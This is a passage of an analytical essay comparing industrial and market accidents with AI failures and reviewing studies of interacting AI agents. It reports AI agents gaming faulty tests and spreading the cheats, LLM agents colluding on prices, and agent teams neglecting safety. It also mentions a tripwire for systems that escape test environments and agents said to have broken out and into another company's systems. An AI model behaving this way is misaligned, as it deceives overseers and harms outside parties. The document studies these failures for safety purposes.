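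Scharre treats this as a normal accident, but his own source undermines the label. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the recognition system's failure was "not exactly a surprise", because it had performed badly in many training exercises. Hopkins made the same complaint about Three Mile Island, that the industry had ignored good warnings. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of military accidents in the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of its cases is the navigation software on the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017. Finding faults in buying and testing is more useful than pointing to complexity in general, because people can correct those faults before a war.

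### Expecting accidents in AI systems

In 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warned of "normal AI accidents". He argued that even AI built for a narrow task often runs inside networks that are opaque and tightly coupled, so an error can spread before anyone detects it. Williams and Yampolskiy go further in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), writing that "at a large enough scale, any system will produce 'normal accidents'." They expect AI to make such accidents more frequent because it makes the systems it is added to harder to understand.

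Like Perrow's original theory, a claim that accidents are inevitable has little practical use without an estimate of how often they will happen. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge this by citing other researchers who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the expected wait for an accident is longer than the system's life. They also borrow the explanation that well-run organizations can fail because staff slowly drift away from written procedures. This does no harm in quiet times, but it leaves staff unable to coordinate closely when an emergency requires it.

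Their paper is more useful on how likely people are to step in before a malfunction becomes an accident. It assesses this likelihood with four measures. Applying them to the two events separates problems that are grouped together under the word "complex."

| Measure | Three Mile Island | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action has serious effects | More than an hour and a half after the operators cut the injection | Seconds to minutes |
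| How well people can see the system's state | Poorly, since no gauge showed the water over the core | Poorly, since nobody could see which buyers would stay |
| Human attention | Constant | Many people were watching, but no rule made anyone review the big sale |
| How easily people can correct a fault | Easily, by turning up the pumps | Easily in the E-mini, by pausing trade; much less so in shares |

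In both cases a remedy was available, but people lacked a clear view of the system, and in the market they also lacked time. An AI system could score badly on all four measures at once if it acted quickly, nobody could follow its reasoning, nobody checked it often and it had no backup.

Williams and Yampolskiy also use Three Mile Island to urge caution about tools that explain what an AI is doing. They argue that an AI that reports only that something is wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a misleading explanation. Their example is a pair of pressure gauges at the plant that disagreed, which added to the confusion. The relief valve's light is a better example, because the utility had added it as a safeguard and it helped to hide the leak. Williams and Yampolskiy are also suspicious of such explanations because of experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected,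 in which one hemisphere confidently invented reasons for what the other had done.

All these comparisons are limited because engineers understood the physics of reactors better than anyone understands large AI models. Anyone who knew the temperature and pressure in the coolant loop could use a table of boiling points to tell whether it held water or steam. Evaluators have no equivalent way to be sure that an AI model that behaved well in tests will behave well in use. This probably makes accidents with AI more likely. It also makes Three Mile Island a poorer guide to preventing them, since the most successful remedies after that accident were displays of quantities that engineers already knew how to calculate.

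### Getting used to warning signs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the companies that build AI than on the machines. Its central idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. An organization departs from its own safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions people regard the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Barkett and colleagues see four things that encourage it: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, information that gets stuck inside an organization, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

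Three Mile Island is one of their three historical cases. They write that the reactor "had accumulated years of minor anomalies", which staff handled with improvised workarounds until these became standard practice. Unit 2 could not have accumulated years of anomalies, because its first chain reaction was exactly a year before the accident and it had been in commercial operation for only three months. The claim makes more sense for the industry as a whole, where the same kind of relief valve had already failed at least 11 times at other plants.

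The plant's records contain better evidence for their thesis. The staff had grown used to a warm pipe below the relief valve, although its temperature was above the level at which one procedure required them to close the block valve. This deviance had become normal within a few months, so on the morning of the accident the crew missed their most direct clue to what was wrong.

It does not explain the most important mistake. The operators cut back the injection pumps because their training had taught them to fear a completely full system, so they were following a bad rule rather than drifting away from a good one. Barkett and colleagues also say that in all three of their cases people raised concerns through proper channels and were overruled. Nobody overruled Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox, but nobody acted on it either.

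Kroll and colleagues are also interested in organizations. They reject the idea that disasters are freak accidents caused by interactions no one could foresee. They list Three Mile Island as a case of poor risk perception because knowledge about the state of maintenance was fragmented. This presumably refers to the closed emergency feedwater valves, which the President's Commission thought made little difference. Dunn's memo would have supported their argument better, because it identified the danger and the remedy 13 months before the accident.

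Both papers find similar habits in AI companies. Kroll and colleagues criticize developers for treating good scores on standard tests as proof of safety, because those scores don't account for where and how people use a model, which is what harm depends on. Barkett and colleagues add that each release that passes without disaster makes it harder to demand stricter evidence for the next. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that the company had grown used to such signs.

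Barkett and colleagues admit that companies that keep revising their safety policies may be learning rather than drifting. They suggest comparing the dates and direction of the changes. A learning company's revisions should follow new safety findings, while a drifting company's should follow its competitors' moves. Nobody had done this comparison when they wrote, so their case about AI is still a hypothesis.

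One of their remedies does fit what happened before Three Mile Island. They want companies to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. Under that rule, Babcock & Wilcox would have had to tell Dunn whether he was right. Kroll and colleagues are wary of treating dissent as a formality. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate did little good when the dissent was insincere, and they argue that a critic needs independence, information and real influence over the decision.

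### Choosing cases because something went wrong

All these arguments start from events that became famous because they went badly, or nearly did. If nine out of ten large organizations work under pressure to produce, about nine out of ten accidents will happen in such organizations even if the pressure doesn't make accidents more likely. To find out whether it does, a researcher also has to look at organizations that had no accident.

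*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) is especially open to this criticism. It groups the flash crash with the 2008 financial crisis, the supply shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and argues that they all show faster, more tightly connected systems losing their "stabilizing frictions". But the friction in 1983 was Petrov, who was still part of the system, and the 2008 crisis built up over years. The list also leaves out fast, connected systems that kept working under stress, such as the E-mini on 9 August 2011.

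*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the crash as a precedent for losing control of AI gradually. Trading firms spent years automating their work before the collapse, which took minutes, and the paper infers that a sudden disaster does not require a sudden advance in technology. That inference holds, but the crash is less convincing as an example of lost control, because most prices were back to normal by three o'clock and regulators later changed the rules.

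People who argue from near misses can reply that it would be absurd to wait until there have been enough full disasters to count. A single case can also establish that something is possible. The Flash Crash showed that heavy trading can mislead a program that treats it as a sign of plentiful buyers, and no number of days without a crash would refute that. Barkett and colleagues say their cases establish how such processes work but "not how often they end in failure". The argument fails when a writer uses such cases as proof of what usually happens.

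### Borrowing the institutions

After the 1979 accident, the nuclear utilities set up INPO to inspect one another's plants and grade them confidentially, and it had some success. Kroll and colleagues name nuclear power among the industries that changed once companies realized their survival depended on safety. They describe that realization in AI as "at best, uneven".

An AI counterpart to INPO would have more difficulty getting its members to share safety practices, because AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour how to run a plant safely. The AI body would also need a regulator with power like the NRC's behind it, since INPO's private criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. However, Barkett and colleagues observe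 that the skill needed to judge the most advanced models builds up inside the companies that make them. This is a reason to use inspectors from within the industry, as INPO does.

Barkett and colleagues prefer models from aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. INPO's confidentiality, by contrast, encourages candour but leaves outsiders unable to judge the results. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects anonymous reports of problems without assigning blame. Aviation combines public investigation with anonymous reporting, and AI could do the same.

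Kroll and colleagues also find a precedent in the software industry. Large internet companies decide in advance how much downtime they will accept from a service. If the service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but the process is designed to discourage them from doing so. The rule works largely because outages hurt the company itself. A company has less reason to restrict itself when the harm falls on outsiders, and for those cases Kroll and colleagues look to regulation.

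Circuit breakers are the other idea often borrowed from the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes them for military AI, modeled on the pauses in trading of single shares that exchanges introduced after the crash. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar safeguard for individual AI systems, called a tripwire. It switches a system off if the system scores much higher than its designers thought possible, because the system has then probably broken out of its test environment and altered the score.

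An exchange can watch for trouble in a single number, the price, and can stop everyone who trades there without causing physical harm. But an AI agent working across many companies' computers may have no single number that reveals trouble and no operator who can halt everything it has started.

Stopping a system is not always safe either. The reactor at Three Mile Island still needed cooling after it shut down because its fuel kept producing decay heat. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to hovering when it flies too low or too fast, which works because hovering is tolerably safe. An agent that halts while running a cooling system or moving a hospital's records may leave things worse than before. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore recommend backups that do not rely on the same AI. If an AI controls an aircraft's landing gear, for instance,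 the crew should also be able to lower it mechanically or hydraulically.

Min and Borch's worry about trading firms all stopping at once also applies to AI. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that many AI products depend on a few underlying models and could fail in the same way. If the products' circuit breakers all responded to the same signal, a hospital, its suppliers and its bank might lose their AI agents in the same minute.

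## Whether interacting AI systems fail in the same way

The comparison between the flash crash and AI depends on the claim that AI systems that behave well alone will sometimes fail when they interact. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this claim in simulated markets and with teams of AI agents. Interaction caused some of the failures they found, but others would have happened without it, because copies of a model that receive the same bad information tend to make the same mistake.

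### AI in real markets

AI agents still do little trading on their own. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

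Officials worry that many firms will come to depend on the same few models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on this in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The document warned that shared models and data could lead institutions to behave alike and worsen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund wrote in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that automated trading could spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers may work less well.

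The Bank of England told Parliament it is testing whether AI agents would herd during a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank is also a partner in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will compare fund managers built from language models with ones that follow fixed rules. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models.

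Neither Breeden nor Adrian named a real market break that AI agents had caused. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built from large language models (LLMs), found that the evidence on herding and collusion comes almost entirely from simulations. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such agents trade real money, and none of the studies surveyed recorded everything an investigator would need to reconstruct a single decision. A break that agents caused might therefore be hard to trace to them.

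### Herding and shared mistakes

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeats an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset of unknown value. Each gets a colour as a private hint about the value and can see what earlier participants did. A participant who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding.

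Four LLMs followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They let other people's trades override the hint at most 9 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals, and when they did, they usually traded against the trend. But the models made very few rational choices when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad.

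This result shows neither complexity nor tight coupling, and it suggests that imitation may be less dangerous among AI traders than among people. But agents that never copy one another can still all sell at once if they interpret the same news in the same way. Hansen and Lee left that risk for others to study.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, did study it. They gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If the rest of a model's behaviour has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, then the average across *N* models has variance:

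(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Averaging more models reduces the variance specific to each model, but not the variance they share. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 was shared. Averaging eight models therefore reduces the variance only to about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent. More capable models were more alike, even when different companies had made them. That trend rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

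Ross and colleagues then built a market in which LLMs traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The more LLMs took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. When LLMs made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

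That would be a serious failure in a real market, but it is weak evidence for the analogy with the flash crash. An agent trading alone would have relied on the same comments and made the same mistake. The agents were dangerous together because nobody was left to trade against them. This is closer to Scharre's worry about thousands of copies of one program than to Perrow's unexpected interactions, and it shows neither complexity nor tight coupling.

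### When each choice depends on the others

A run on an investment fund involves more interaction, because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated one with two kinds of AI investor. The first kind learned by trial and error. During training, staying invested sometimes left these investors with nothing, while withdrawing always paid a little. Each loss made staying look worse to them, until they all withdrew even when the fund was sound.

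Anand and colleagues found that LLM investors never withdrew from a sound fund. Their decisions became unpredictable when the fund was in middling condition, where economic theory says that either everyone could stay or everyone could leave. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model a slightly different private hint about the fund's health, the models' predictions converged and they acted alike.

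*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a task in which agents needed to spread out. Groups of nine chose between services with limited room, and at most eight agents could finish. The groups wasted less capacity when each agent had a different number in its instructions than when all nine had the same number. Two of the models chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the difference in waste came from how the choices were divided within each group.

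In both experiments, the group does badly without any one agent making an obvious error, which is a fairly simple kind of interactive complexity. Different information helped in both, but it did so by making the fund's investors more alike and the other agents less alike, so "use more varied agents" is poor general advice.

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a market of five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers over 30 rounds. Groups of sellers running different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running the same model. Ren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 agents soon set prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Collusion that nobody designed is a form of complexity, but it does not show tight coupling, because a regulator who notices it still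 has time to act.

None of this reproduces the feedback of 2010, when heavier trading in one minute made a program sell faster in the next. The auction and Ross and colleagues' market both advanced in rounds, so no agent had to act before it was ready. Testing for tight coupling would require a market that kept moving while the models were computing their responses.

### How cheating spreads

Teams of AI agents have already caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Controlled experiments show more clearly what changes when agents work together.

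Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass it. They were forbidden to get around the tests and told to stop and explain if they could not finish.

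Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

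The neighbour figures alone do not prove that cheating spread, because agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence, since Vaid changed only what the shared record contained. They also showed that part of the effect does not require a teammate, because 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

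An automatic check meant to keep out bad work approved a cheat, and other agents took the approval as permission, which is the best evidence of interactive complexity in any of the experiments. The approval was accurate in a narrow sense, like the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island, because the code had passed the tests. Catching cheats did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

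The agents were not tightly coupled. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, which left time to respond. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Timing still mattered. In the team experiments, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it showed no verdict.

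The cheating did not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

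### Jobs that no agent takes on

Agents can also make a team less safe when each does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

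The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each brings the average to $1,445 per patient. Faced with this tradeoff, teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on the other.

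Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole or try to fix harm they noticed. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, averaged across models, fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its classifications.

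Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked for safety problems. Neither did a group chat, or telling every agent it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a written safety specification from the project manager. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so other models might respond differently.

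The sepsis failure involves some complexity, since modules that looked fine to the agents writing them could combine into software that missed patients. It involves no tight coupling, because the agents had time to test the whole program. The failure looks more like Babcock & Wilcox's handling of Dunn's memo, where several people knew of a danger and nobody was required to resolve it, than like an unforeseeable accident.

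### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinator serve everybody, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator.

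In larger teams, many agents never acted. With one OpenAI model, the share that acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams improved results at every size. These results are weak evidence of complexity, because the main problem was that no agent set priorities. The comparison also favours the lead agent, which sees every request at once, and people with competing interests may not agree to share one.

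Separate agents did not always do worse than the coordinator. They had to find urgent appointments in a fully booked clinic and rebook the patients they displaced. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator with the original instructions. If better instructions can remove the gap, the failure was not inevitable in Perrow's sense.

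The closest match to both complexity and tight coupling came from a task in which agents placed a group food order or travel booking. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that would place the order, but it was in that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67 percent. The agent often committed the whole group before a request already sent could affect the decision.

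Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 percent of reruns, compared with 46 percent without the rule. The rule let the platform check that the agent had the missing information before letting it continue, whereas the E-mini's five-second pause could only give buyers time to arrive.
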